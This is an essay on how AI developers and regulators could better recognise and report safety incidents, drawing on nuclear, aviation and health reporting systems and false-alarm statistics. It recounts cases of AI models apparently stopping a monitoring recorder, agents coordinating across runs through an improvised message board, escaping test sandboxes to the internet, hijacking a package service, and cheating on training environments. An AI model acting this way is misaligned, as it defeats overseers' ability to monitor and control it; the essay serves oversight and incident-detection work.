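| Part of the deception category | Questions that provide evidence | What the reviewer or lawyers still decide |
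|---|---|---|
| The model subverted controls or monitoring | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Whether the model caused it |
| It used deceptive techniques against the developer | 4 and 5 | Whether this amounts to deception |
| The setting was not an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | 6 | Whether the design covered what actually happened |
| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None | All of it |

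No question mentions catastrophic risk, because nobody can observe it in a log. Question 3 includes the words "whatever the likely cause" because the engineer on run 212 stopped investigating once she had a likely cause in mind. The answer to question 6 can't cancel a flag, because signs of hacking look normal in a test of hacking. That may be why OpenAI's on-call staff let their evaluation continue on 27 June.

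Questions 1 to 4 pass the four tests only if the evaluation software displays connections, credentials and the state of each monitor next to the score. The engineer's overnight batch had four hundred runs, so software would also have to fill in most of the answers. Question 5 is the weakest because, to answer it for run 212, she would have needed the second log, which her colleague did not find until April.

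### What the questions would have caught

| Event | Likely answer | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Run 212, 2 March | "Yes" to 3 | A reviewer has the run by 3 March and can look for the cause |
| OpenAI, late May | "Yes" to 1 and 4 | Someone outside the team hears about the message board and the internet access a month before the June alert |
| OpenAI, 27 June | "Yes" to 1 and 4 | The run may still continue, but a second person examines that decision |
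| OpenAI, 5 July | "Yes" to 2 | The reviewer can connect the takeover of the package service with the earlier flags |
| Anthropic, January and April | "No" to 1 from the test plan, "yes" from the network logs | Depends on where staff look |

Most of the gain at OpenAI would have come from sending every flag to the same reviewer. That person would have had facts otherwise spread across several teams, but could still have made the same mistake as the on-call staff.

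In the Anthropic cases, even a sensible question like question 1 could have drawn a wrong answer. Staff believed the tests had no internet connection, so someone answering from memory or the test plan would have put "no" in good faith. The instructions would have to make the network log the only accepted evidence.

The six questions would miss some events. A model might deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do, without stopping a monitor or accessing a forbidden system. Some patterns may be visible only across many runs, as when agents at OpenAI cooperated from separate runs, so somebody would have to count the flags by cause as well as read them one at a time. The questions also cover only evaluations. Staff who use a model for everyday coding and the security team that guards the weights would each need their own list, much as pilots and mechanics do in aviation.

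A flag might not have led to a report either, because California interprets its law so narrowly. The questions only improve the chance that someone with the right knowledge looks at an event.

### How lists go wrong

Lists of reportable events go out of date. Few people drafting one in 2024 would have thought of agents that leave notes for one another in a package service. A legislature that has to amend a statute to add each item will always be behind, which is one reason Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to adjust reporting rules. They add that agencies should also remove items, because some kinds of event will become less worth reporting once people understand them. A company can revise its internal list far more easily than a state can revise a law, and could do so after every incident the list missed.

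People also read lists narrowly. If the list says that a recorder "stopped", an engineer may ignore one that kept running but recorded nothing. Hospital staff seem to have ignored some harm events because they were not on the mandatory list. They did report every fall, but a fall is a plain, visible event that a list describes well.

A mandatory list may affect how developers train their models. Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) considers what would happen if developers had to report every escape from a test environment. A developer could reduce its reports by training a model that doesn't try to escape, or by ending up with one that tries only when nobody is watching. The authority would see fewer reports in both cases, which is a reason to check independently whether the list still catches reportable events. The same problem applies to any trigger that depends on visible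 misbehaviour, including the deception category as California wrote it.

The most common objection is that a long list produces too many reports. Every rejected take-off is reportable, even if the cause is mundane, and every recorder that crashes because of a full disk would be a "yes" to question 3. Inside a company, the extra work falls to whoever reviews the flags. Whether it also falls to the government depends on how much reporting the law makes mandatory, which the industry and its critics disagree about.

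### How much should be mandatory?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants mandatory reporting to be narrow. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it argues that definitions of reportable events should be specific enough for companies to apply consistently, and tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. The agency may overlook a serious event among the reports if the definitions are too broad, and companies will interpret vague definitions differently, so their reports won't be comparable.

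The Forum would leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary sharing. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with limits on how recipients may use it. The Forum fears that companies would share less if taking part could create a duty to report. It says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't say what they were or how many warnings members exchanged.

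Arnold and Llerena want the opposite. They think the law should cover whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks:

- unexpected events
- signs of advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity
- failures of safety or security

An event could be reportable without deception or loss of control, though either would be enough. To offset this broader trigger, the reports would be light. Existing state laws require little more than a date and a short description, so widening them would add relatively little burden for companies, and legislators could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. Companies could cover many events in periodic reports, which the law could let them aggregate and anonymise. If a quick report would interfere with fixing the problem, a brief notice would be enough at first.

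Neither proposal solves the problem of recognising a reportable event. Arnold and Llerena's criteria are hard for an engineer to apply because she can't easily judge what would change the government's understanding. A light report takes little work to send, but the company still has to find the event, assess it and decide to report it.

The Forum's proposal relies on companies to share near misses that they have recognised. So far they share them with one another, and the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments. A developer might misread run 212 and not realise it has anything to share, or read it correctly and keep quiet for commercial reasons. The Forum's members also have an interest in opposing a broader duty, because they would have to comply with it. The argument about volume could still be right, since an agency with a handful of staff could easily receive more reports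 than it can review, but the members' interest is a reason to want figures.

Breadth and vagueness are also separate problems. The trigger "any rejected take-off" is broad, since it includes harmless events, but it is precise. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is narrow and vague. A fairly broad reporting duty can therefore meet the Forum's demand for precision, as long as it is defined by observable events. The Forum's preference for harm categories is harder to reconcile with early warning, because developers often cannot see the harm.

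How broad the mandatory part should be depends mainly on how many events a given list would produce at a frontier developer each month and what share of near misses companies already disclose voluntarily. Nobody has published either figure. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches without a legal duty, which supports the Forum's case a little, but both did so only after another company had gone public.

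The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, takes a middle course. It would remove the requirement of death or injury from the categories for access to weights and loss of control, so a theft of weights would be reportable as soon as somebody discovered it. Both categories would become broader, and the weights category would also be easier to apply, but loss of control would be no clearer. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox, but recommends that Congress define the term so that it clearly does. The bill keeps California's deception wording almost unchanged.

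### A list with a general clause

A rule can also combine a list of observable events with a general clause for everything else. The WHO's rules list diseases that countries must always notify. Countries must also assess other events with a set decision procedure and report any that "may constitute" an international emergency within 24 hours of the assessment, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. Aviation supplements its mandatory list with a voluntary channel for events the list may not capture and hazards that only the reporter has perceived.

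The closest American proposal for AI is the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from June 2026. A developer would have seven days to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a listed activity has occurred. The list includes a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, and none of these has to cause harm to be reportable. The Secretary of Commerce could add to the list by regulation.

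An engineer can see unauthorised access. The bill's clause on near misses is much harder to apply, because someone must judge that serious harm was reasonably likely and that only luck or another factor unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. An engineer could not make that judgement from a log, although a specialist with a week to investigate might.

Some invented figures show what a combination might achieve. Suppose staff who have only a general clause correctly interpret 40% of the reportable events they notice, as in the earlier example of 1,000 events. A list then covers 70% of such events, and staff recognise 90% of those. For the remaining 30% they rely on the clause and still recognise 40%. Together they recognise:

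0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

The danger is that people check the list, find nothing and stop thinking. If that cuts their recognition of unlisted events from 40% to 10%, the total falls to 66%, which is still well above 40%. The list would do more harm than good only if it aged so badly that it covered less than 37.5% of reportable events:

0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) < 0.4, so c < 0.375

This calculation leaves out the burden of false alarms, and the 90% figure is a guess based on how well people report plain events such as falls. If staff recognised only half of the listed events, the list would add much less. The result still suggests that an imperfect list is worth having if someone updates it.

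The list and the clause also suit different people. A clause about reasonable belief in a critical safety incident suits reviewers and lawyers, who know what the category means. Engineers could have a plainer one, such as "report anything about a run that you can't explain". That might have worked for the team at OpenAI that came across an improvised message board. It wouldn't have worked for run 212, because the engineer thought she could explain the gap. She would have passed it on only if the list had included a specific item about stopped recorders.

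## Who screens the reports, and how many false alarms to expect

A list that covers every stopped recorder will produce a lot of reports about full disks, and somebody has to read them. American nuclear plants have handled a similar problem for decades by letting anyone at the plant record that something is wrong, however minor, and having a smaller group with more training decide later whether the plant must report it to the regulator.

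### Record first, decide later

Nuclear plants must promptly find and correct conditions that could affect safety, so each runs a "corrective action program". A worker who notices a problem writes a condition report, and the plant decides later how much the problem matters. *Models For Automated Screening Of Condition Report*, a software summary from the Idaho National Laboratory (INL), describes reporting as both an opportunity and a responsibility for employees. *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), says entries range from a cracked sidewalk to conditions that could make the plant unsafe. A typical plant receives 10,000 or more reports a year, or at least 27 a day.

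EPRI's *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), a guide from the power industry's research institute, describes what usually happens next:

1. The worker's manager checks that the report is accurate and considers how serious it is.
2. A screening committee decides whether the condition could affect safety or quality, which group owns it and what work it needs.
3. A regulatory group checks some or all of the reports against the reporting rules.

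Every report goes to the same place, so the person who found the problem doesn't have to think about the law or decide whether to escalate.

The engineer on run 212 also wrote down what she saw, but only people who fix bugs read her ticket. At a nuclear plant, her report would have gone to a committee that also asks what else the fault might mean.

The committee can still misjudge an entry. NEI concedes that the outcome may depend on who reviews the entry and how well they know the equipment. The work also takes senior staff many hours each week.

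### What the trained staff decide

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two main rules on reporting events. One (10 CFR 50.72) requires a telephone call, and the other (10 CFR 50.73) a written report within 60 days of discovery. Many events need both. These are some of the events that require a call:

| Event | Latest time for the call |
|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | 1 hour after the declaration |
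| The plant starts a shutdown that its operating limits require | 4 hours |
| The protection system shuts down a running reactor, unless staff planned it | 4 hours |
| A radioactively contaminated person has to go to an outside medical facility | 8 hours |
| Something could have stopped a system from performing its safety function | 8 hours |
| The plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours |

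Anyone in the control room can recognise the first four, but the last two take expertise. NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, the 2013 edition of its manual on these rules, allows for "engineering judgment", which can be a formal analysis or the view of a technically qualified person. The manual suggests recording who made the judgement, when and why, which would also let an outsider check a decision not to report.

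The 60 days for the written report generally start when a technician sees the problem, even if an engineer reviews it later. If this rule had covered run 212, the period would have run from 2 March to 1 May. The safety team understood the event on 27 April, so the company would have had four days left, and the lawyers' determination on 5 May would have come too late. An exception might have helped the company. When staff discover a condition that nobody had recognised before, they may need to evaluate it first, at a speed that matches its importance to safety. A plant can also withdraw a report that turns out to be unnecessary.

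### When the trained staff apply the wrong test

A third rule, Part 21, shows how the second stage can fail even if the first works. Congress required plants to report defects in safety equipment that *could* create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC says individual directors and responsible officers have this duty, as well as the company.

In 1991 the NRC revised Part 21 to spare plants from reporting the same defect twice. The change let a plant meet its Part 21 duty by evaluating and reporting a defect under the event rules. But the event rules have different criteria. Suppose a safety pump fails because of a design flaw, and the backup pump works. The plant has not lost its safety function, so the event rules generally do not require a report. Yet Congress wanted flaws like this reported, because the same flaw could disable both pumps next time, at this plant or at another that bought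 the same model.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011) found that companies running at least 28% of American reactors checked the event rules and, as standard practice, stopped if they found nothing to report. NRC staff went through ten months of event reports and found 24 that described apparent Part 21 defects which nobody had reported as such. The auditors searched a partly overlapping period themselves and found 11, though NRC staff agreed with them on only five. The auditors also read the control room logs of three reactors and found several safety component failures below the event threshold for every one the plant reported.

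The plants had some excuse, as the NRC's rules and guidance were, in the inspector general's words, "contradictory and unclear". In its notice explaining the 1991 change, the NRC said that if a plant evaluated an event under the event rules and found it not reportable, that evaluation satisfied Part 21. Its 2000 manual said that the only defects reportable under Part 21 alone would be in spare parts on the shelf. Some of the NRC's own inspectors read the rules the same way, and one thought Part 21 was mainly the manufacturer's responsibility. The routine inspection programme did not require anyone to check for these lapses, and the NRC had not fined a plant over them in at least eight years.

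The failure therefore came at the last of the five steps. Workers had noticed the broken parts and written them down, and specialists had assessed them, but against the wrong rule. The plants were following published guidance, so this does not look like concealment. It was also hard to correct. NRC staff were still working on the audit's recommendations six years later, according to the memo *Status of Recommendations* (Ordaz, 2017). *Event Report Guidelines* (LaFlamme, 2024), a supplement to the manual, added guidance on one of the event criteria, and in February 2026 the NRC said it was reviewing all its regulations (NRC, 2026).

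A frontier developer could easily make the same mistake, because it also faces overlapping rules with different thresholds. A lawyer who checks a theft of model weights only against California's narrower rule could miss the five-day deadline in the EU's Code of Practice. The safest form for the second stage has a separate line for each rule, and the reviewer answers every line even after answering "no" on one.

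Plants can also miss patterns among entries that individually fall below a threshold. In a separate inquiry into counterfeit and fraudulent parts, the NRC's inspector general concluded that nobody knew how many were in use. Plants did not usually have to track them unless a case was serious or reportable under Part 21, and the corrective action programmes did not specifically track them. Writing everything down is of limited use if nobody can count the entries of one kind. An AI company would want to know that this was the thirteenth recorder crash and that the cause of only three was known.

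### The same question in three places

Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely look for near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A developer could build one without new software, because its engineers already write down most of what goes wrong. It would have to add one question to the forms they use, along the lines of the observable triggers described earlier:

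*Did a monitor, log or access control stop or lose data, or did the model do something outside the test plan? (Yes / No / Can't tell)*

| Where the question appears | When someone answers it | What that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bug tracker, for faults in logging, sandboxes or permissions | When the fault appears | Catches an event that looks like a routine fault |
| Evaluation sign-off, before anyone uses the results | When a batch of runs ends | Catches a run with a good score and no ticket |
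| Postmortem, the written review after an outage or security problem | Days or weeks later | Catches what people missed while they were busy with repairs |

The wording should be the same in all three so that the answers go into one queue and a reviewer can count them together. On run 212, the question in the bug tracker would have led to a report, provided the engineer read it before she typed "disk full". OpenAI's responders rebuilt a hijacked package service on 5 July, and a postmortem with this question might have prompted them to ask what the agents had been doing there.

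The reviewers would need evidence, enough understanding of evaluations to doubt an easy explanation, and a lawyer they could consult. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep three kinds of information for investigators: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. For run 212, that would mean the commands before the gap, the recorder's version and whether the model had permission to stop it. A reviewer who receives only "recorder crashed, reran fine" will probably close the ticket too.

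The obvious weakness is that an engineer who has clicked "No" to a routine question two hundred times will click it again without thinking. So software should fill in whatever it can, as with the six questions.

### Why most flags will be false

Even a good screening process will mostly produce false alarms when real events are rare. Three numbers determine how many:

- *r*, the prevalence, is the share of all anomalies that really are reportable.
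- *s*, the detection rate, is the share of reportable events that the process flags.
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless anomalies that it flags by mistake.

Out of all anomalies, a share *rs* are real events that get a flag, and a share (1 − *r*)*f* are harmless ones that get a flag anyway. So the share of flags that are real is:

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Suppose a developer's systems record 100,000 anomalies in a year, of which 10 are reportable. The screening catches 90% of the real events and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, which sounds excellent. It flags 9 real events and about 1,000 harmless ones:

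9 / (9 + 999.9) ≈ 0.009

Fewer than one flag in a hundred marks a real event. At 15 minutes each, the flags would take one person about 250 hours to review, or just over six working weeks.

| Screening process | Real events flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| It catches every real event | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
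| A reviewer then passes on 90% of real flags and 2% of false ones | 8.1 | 20 | 29% |

Better detection finds one more event but hardly changes the workload. To reduce the workload, the company has to lower the false-alarm rate or add a second stage, as nuclear plants do. Adding a second stage lowers the overall detection rate from 90% to 81%, because a real event now has to be recognised at both stages. The last row is also based on the optimistic assumption that false alarms that pass the first stage are no harder for the reviewer to recognise than ordinary ones.

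Reviewing flags can be worthwhile even when few of them are real. If each review costs $50 of someone's time, 1,009 reviews cost about $50,000, or roughly $5,600 for each real event found. A frontier developer would surely pay that to learn that a model had sabotaged its monitoring, but a small government office would have a harder time reviewing all 1,009 flags.

### Reviewers who rarely see a real case

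The detection rate, which the formula treats as fixed, falls when there is less to find. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In later experiments with simulated X-rays of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues found that when weapons were rare, the main effect was that people said "yes" less readily. They could still tell a weapon from a hairdryer fairly well. Long runs of images without weapons raise the same signal detection threshold that the short lesson on legal matters lowered.

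Most of the volunteers were not professionals, and looking at pictures for a few seconds is very different from reading a log, but the effect also appears among experts doing their own jobs. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

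The reviewer in the worked example is in nearly the same position as the volunteers in the hardest condition, since 0.9% of her flags are real. If she misses 30% of the real events instead of the 10% assumed in the table, she catches 6.3 of the 9. The miss rate for log review could be quite different, and nobody has published a measurement of it. One remedy that helped in the luggage experiments was short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback.

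Reviewers at Anthropic have dismissed real flags, though probably not because real problems were rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the company's training environments for tasks that a model can cheat on. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In some cases reviewers dismissed flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. When Anthropic froze changes for about a month to overhaul the system, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use. With flaws that common, the likelier cause of the dismissals is the backlog, or perhaps too lenient a standard for dismissing a flag, which the company says it is now tightening.

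### When penalties produce too many reports

Raising the fine for missed reports too far can make the reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, shows this in a model of the rules against money laundering. Banks watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones, and the government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. It can fine a bank that fails to report a case of laundering. If the fine is very high, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that it hardly suspects. The government then receives more reports but learns less from them about where to look. Takáts found American evidence consistent with this.

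The same reasoning applies to the 1,009 flags above. Suppose reviewing a flag costs the developer $50, filing a report costs $100, and outsiders later discover one in ten of the events it failed to report. The developer can either file all 1,009 without review, or review them and file only the 28 that pass, risking a fine for the 0.9 real events its reviewer is expected to miss.

| Fine for a missed report | Expected cost of reviewing first | Cost of filing everything | Reports the agency receives |
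|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $62,000 | $101,000 | 28 |
| $1 million | $143,000 | $101,000 | 1,009 |

With the higher fine, the developer saves money by abandoning its second stage and leaving that work to the agency. The agency gets one more real event, on average, and about 980 more false alarms.

No AI regulator is likely to face such a flood of reports soon. The state laws cover very few events, and a report to the government can bring investigators and bad press, which cost a developer far more than $100. The risk would grow if legislators broadened the duty to report and simplified the reports, as Arnold and Llerena propose, but kept the million-dollar fines. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report. A fee seems a poor idea for AI incidents, because the government wants to hear about near misses, which companies already have little reason to report. California already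 requires developers to explain why an incident qualifies, and that effort acts like a small fee.

Managers can create the same problem inside a company. If they discipline an engineer for failing to flag something, her colleagues will start flagging everything.

### What software can take over

The nuclear industry has tried to automate some of this screening. An early idea was to search condition reports for keywords, but this can flag irrelevant reports. In EPRI's example, a rule that looks for the name of an emergency cooling system also flags a report that an operator was late for training on that system. Newer tools learn from past decisions instead. INL's *MIRACLE* estimates how likely a report is to describe a condition adverse to quality and gives a confidence score, so people can concentrate on the doubtful reports.

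Reportability is harder for software to judge. EPRI says that plants have very few reportable events on which to train a model. AI developers have even fewer past cases. EPRI considers full automation of the reportability review unlikely, but thinks software can decide which reports need a specialist if its designers tune it to miss as little as possible. Nuclearn, which wrote the guide, works on this kind of automation and so has an interest in it, which makes its caution more persuasive.

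Software companies routinely use automated monitors, with mixed results for AI services. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed several years of incidents at Microsoft. They found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of the reason is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were also adapted from tools for ordinary services, which can count failed requests but are poor at recognising a bad answer. One monitor raised an alarm when more than 4% of calls had failed in an hour, so it would not go off if a model answered every call with nonsense.

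The false-alarm rate was 11.0% for the AI services and 3.8% for the others. These figures appear to be shares of all logged incidents, so roughly nine out of ten AI incidents were real. That share is a hundred times higher than in the worked example, but monitors for deception may not do as well, because failed requests are common and easy to measure, and the share of real flags rises with prevalence. The study also found that customers and engineers noticed things no one had written a monitor for. This finding is more likely to apply to deception, and it is a good reason to keep a channel open for their reports. Those reports took more work to handle, since many went to the wrong team first, and the average AI incident took about 70% longer to resolve than others.

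A monitor also misses any event in a transcript it doesn't screen. If a company screens 10% of its transcripts with a tool that detects 90% of events, it detects only 9% of events overall. Before August 2026, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. It has since added a classifier that works during the run. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The block doesn't depend on that person interpreting the alert correctly, but somebody still has to decide whether the event is reportable.

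### Searching 481 million transcripts

After Anthropic discovered that it had missed one of its four break-ins, it ran the largest published search of this kind, covering roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to the second, in which Claude read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

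Using people for this screening would have been impractical, because at one minute per transcript the second stage alone would have taken about 77 years of full-time work. The four incidents spanned seven runs, so about one transcript in 69 million was a serious case, or about one in 1.3 million of those that reached the second stage. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to read.

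A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so finding four out of four can't rule out a detection rate that low. This calculation also overstates the evidence because it treats the incidents as independent, when all four came from tests built by the same outside firm with the same kind of mistake in the network settings. Anthropic also knew about the incidents before it began the search, and people tend to design searches that find what they already know is there.

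Claude also never read the 472 million transcripts without signs of internet access, which is where an event like run 212 would be. Any monitor that relies on a model's stated reasoning can also be misled by it. The search is good evidence that Anthropic did not have many similar break-ins in those records, but it doesn't show how many reportable events of other kinds they contain.

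## Finding events that the company did not report

Anthropic's search covered one company's records, and Anthropic chose what to look for. A regulator that wants to know how many events developers miss has less information. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The office must send it to the Legislature and the Governor, according to the codified text on CounselStack. As of early December 2026, the state does not appear to have published any count of the reports it has received.

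A low number of reports will be hard to interpret. If each reportable event has a 0.14 chance of reaching the authority, as in the earlier example of 1,000 events, ten events in a year would produce no reports 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). Comparing companies is also hard, because a developer that reports two of its four events looks worse than one that reports none of its ten. A rising count could mean more incidents or engineers who have become better at recognising them.

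In California a low count could also reflect the narrow wording of the law. The state's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Yet the state had decided that the best known of these, the Hugging Face breach, fell below the reporting threshold. Developers could therefore have recognised all of these incidents without being required to report any of them.

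### Estimating what nobody found

A second list of events, compiled independently, makes it possible to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose a developer's self-reports for one year cover 12 events. A reviewer who hasn't seen those reports goes through the records and finds 15, and six events appear on both lists. The self-reports therefore caught six of the reviewer's 15, or 40%. If they caught the same share of all events, then 12 is 40% of the total:

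12 × 15 / 6 = 30

The two lists contain 21 different events, so about nine are on neither. The hospital record reviews treated the physicians' list as complete, whereas this method also allows for events that the reviewer missed.

Ecologists count fish this way, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. In *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates and the Extent of Registration* (1949), Chandra Sekar and Deming used the method to estimate how many births and deaths were missing from official registers near Calcutta, with house-to-house interviews as the second list. A closer parallel is *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2008), in which Boden and Ozonoff matched employers' injury reports in six American states with workers' compensation claims and found that both sources missed a substantial number of injuries.

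The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. If the lists had shared four events, the estimate would be 45, and if they had shared eight, it would be about 23.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, so that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. A conspicuous event, such as a break-in that took a service offline, will probably be on both lists, while a quiet one like run 212 will probably be on neither. The invented figures below show how a much larger number of events could produce the same 12, 15 and 6.

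| | Conspicuous events | Quiet events | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really happened | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| On the self-report list | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| On the reviewer's list | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| On both lists | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The formula still gives 30, although there were 80 events. The overlap consists of conspicuous events, so both sources look more thorough than they are. Chandra Sekar and Deming dealt with this problem by dividing the cases into similar groups and estimating each separately. This gives the right answer for the conspicuous events, 10 × 12 / 6 = 20, but no answer for the quiet ones, because the lists have none of them in common and the formula divides by zero. The regulator can still learn from this that the figure of 30 is unreliable.

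The overlap between two searches can be misleading if both miss the same kinds of incident. Anthropic's first search found three incidents and its wider scan found four, so the formula gives a total of four, which would mean that none were missed. But both searches looked for internet access, so both would have missed incidents that didn't involve it.

The estimate can also be too high. If the company's ticket describes a "recorder crash" and the reviewer's notes describe a model stopping a process, whoever compares the lists may count one event as two, which shrinks the overlap and inflates the total. The total also rises if the reviewer lists events that aren't reportable. The method works best with plain categories that the company and the reviewer apply in the same way, such as "the model reached a system outside the test plan". It also requires details of each event, so outsiders couldn't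 apply it to the aggregated figures that California will publish. The state could apply the method itself if it had the second list.

### What each outside check replaces

A second list of events has to come from somebody who doesn't rely on the company to recognise them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement relies on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the law more favourably, as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and empowering government bodies to verify what the companies claim, an approach first set out by Bommasani and colleagues. ARI's criticism seems more accurate for unreported events, because journalists, whistleblowers and prosecutors can act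 only on something that somebody has already recognised.

Each of the four main checks replaces different steps on the way from an event to a report.

| Check | Steps it can replace | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of logs | Noticing, interpretation and escalation | A record of the event, and access to it |
| Periodic reports | Escalation, and the decision to file | Someone who looks before signing |
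| Reports from victims and the public | Recording and noticing | Effects outside the company |
| Whistleblowers | Escalation and filing | Someone who has recognised the event |

**Log review** is the only one of the four likely to catch run 212. A reviewer who reads the ticket in March would not need the engineer to suspect anything. The reviewer could also give a second opinion on the lawyers' decisions not to report.

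Reading every closed ticket about monitors, sandboxes and permissions, plus a small random sample of the others to check for events outside those categories, is more efficient than reading records at random. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* records contains no reportable event, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A reviewer who reads 3,000 randomly chosen closed tickets and finds nothing can therefore conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is reportable. If the company closes 100,000 tickets a year, it could still have missed as many as 100 events.

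**Periodic reports** are due whether or not anything has happened. California already collects summaries of internal risk, but companies don't have to mention monitoring failures in them. The summaries would be more useful if companies had to state how many times a monitor stopped during the quarter, in how many of those cases staff established the cause, and how they did so. Someone would have to count the stoppages, and a company with none would have to enter a zero, which is more informative than silence because it can be false. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A zero entered without checking might not qualify for that exception.

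**Victims and the public** may notice events that the company misses, and they can use California's reporting channel. Hugging Face noticed that agents had broken in but couldn't tell whose they were. A report from a victim is therefore most useful to an authority that can ask several developers to check their logs for the same date and address.

Run 212 had no victim who could report it. Where there is a victim, they may also be in a country with nowhere to send a report. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

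### Why whistleblowers cannot fill the gap

A whistleblower has to know about something that the company has not disclosed. Legal protection can help an employee whose manager tells her to close a ticket that worries her, but the engineer on run 212 was not worried and so had nothing to report.

SB 53 also protects fewer people than its reputation suggests. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. The act protects all employees who report violations of it. It protects those who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It isn't clear exactly who counts as a covered employee, and the protection extends only to people whose employment contracts come under California law. *California AI Law Created Illusion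 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

If the engineer on run 212 suspected sabotage but was not a covered employee, her protection could depend on whether her employer's silence violated the act, a question lawyers find hard. The act does not protect contractors or former employees. Staff at a firm like Irregular, which built Anthropic's tests, may see the evidence first but not be covered.

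Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that, for publicly released models, the burden of reporting a concrete catastrophic risk falls solely on whistleblowers until harm occurs. The argument overlooks the deception category, which requires no harm, but California has read that category so narrowly that the criticism is mostly fair.

### Testing recognition directly

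All these checks look for events after the fact. A company can also stage events and see what its staff do, with the advantage that it knows the right answer in advance.

The version that is easier to run uses written scenarios. Engineers would read perhaps 20 realistic tickets and say what they would do with each. Half would contain something that should go to a reviewer, such as an error message that conflicts with the log, and half would be ordinary faults, so engineers couldn't get full marks by flagging everything. If only half of the engineers were first asked whether each event might be reportable, the test would also measure how that question affects their responses.

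People tend to do better on written tests than at work. In *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea and Pneumonia in Rural India* (2015), Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues gave health workers written cases and later sent them unannounced actors who described a sick child at home. The health workers treated the written cases considerably better than the acted ones. An engineer who knows she is being tested on suspicious logs will likewise be more likely to suspect a problem than she would at work with four hundred results to check.

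Planted events avoid this problem. Someone with authority inserts a harmless fake into the normal flow of work, for instance a run whose recorder appears to stop for nine minutes, and records how far it gets and how long it takes. Suppose the company plants 20 in a quarter:

| Stage | Events remaining | Rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 20 | |
| Someone opened the log or a ticket | 14 | 70% |
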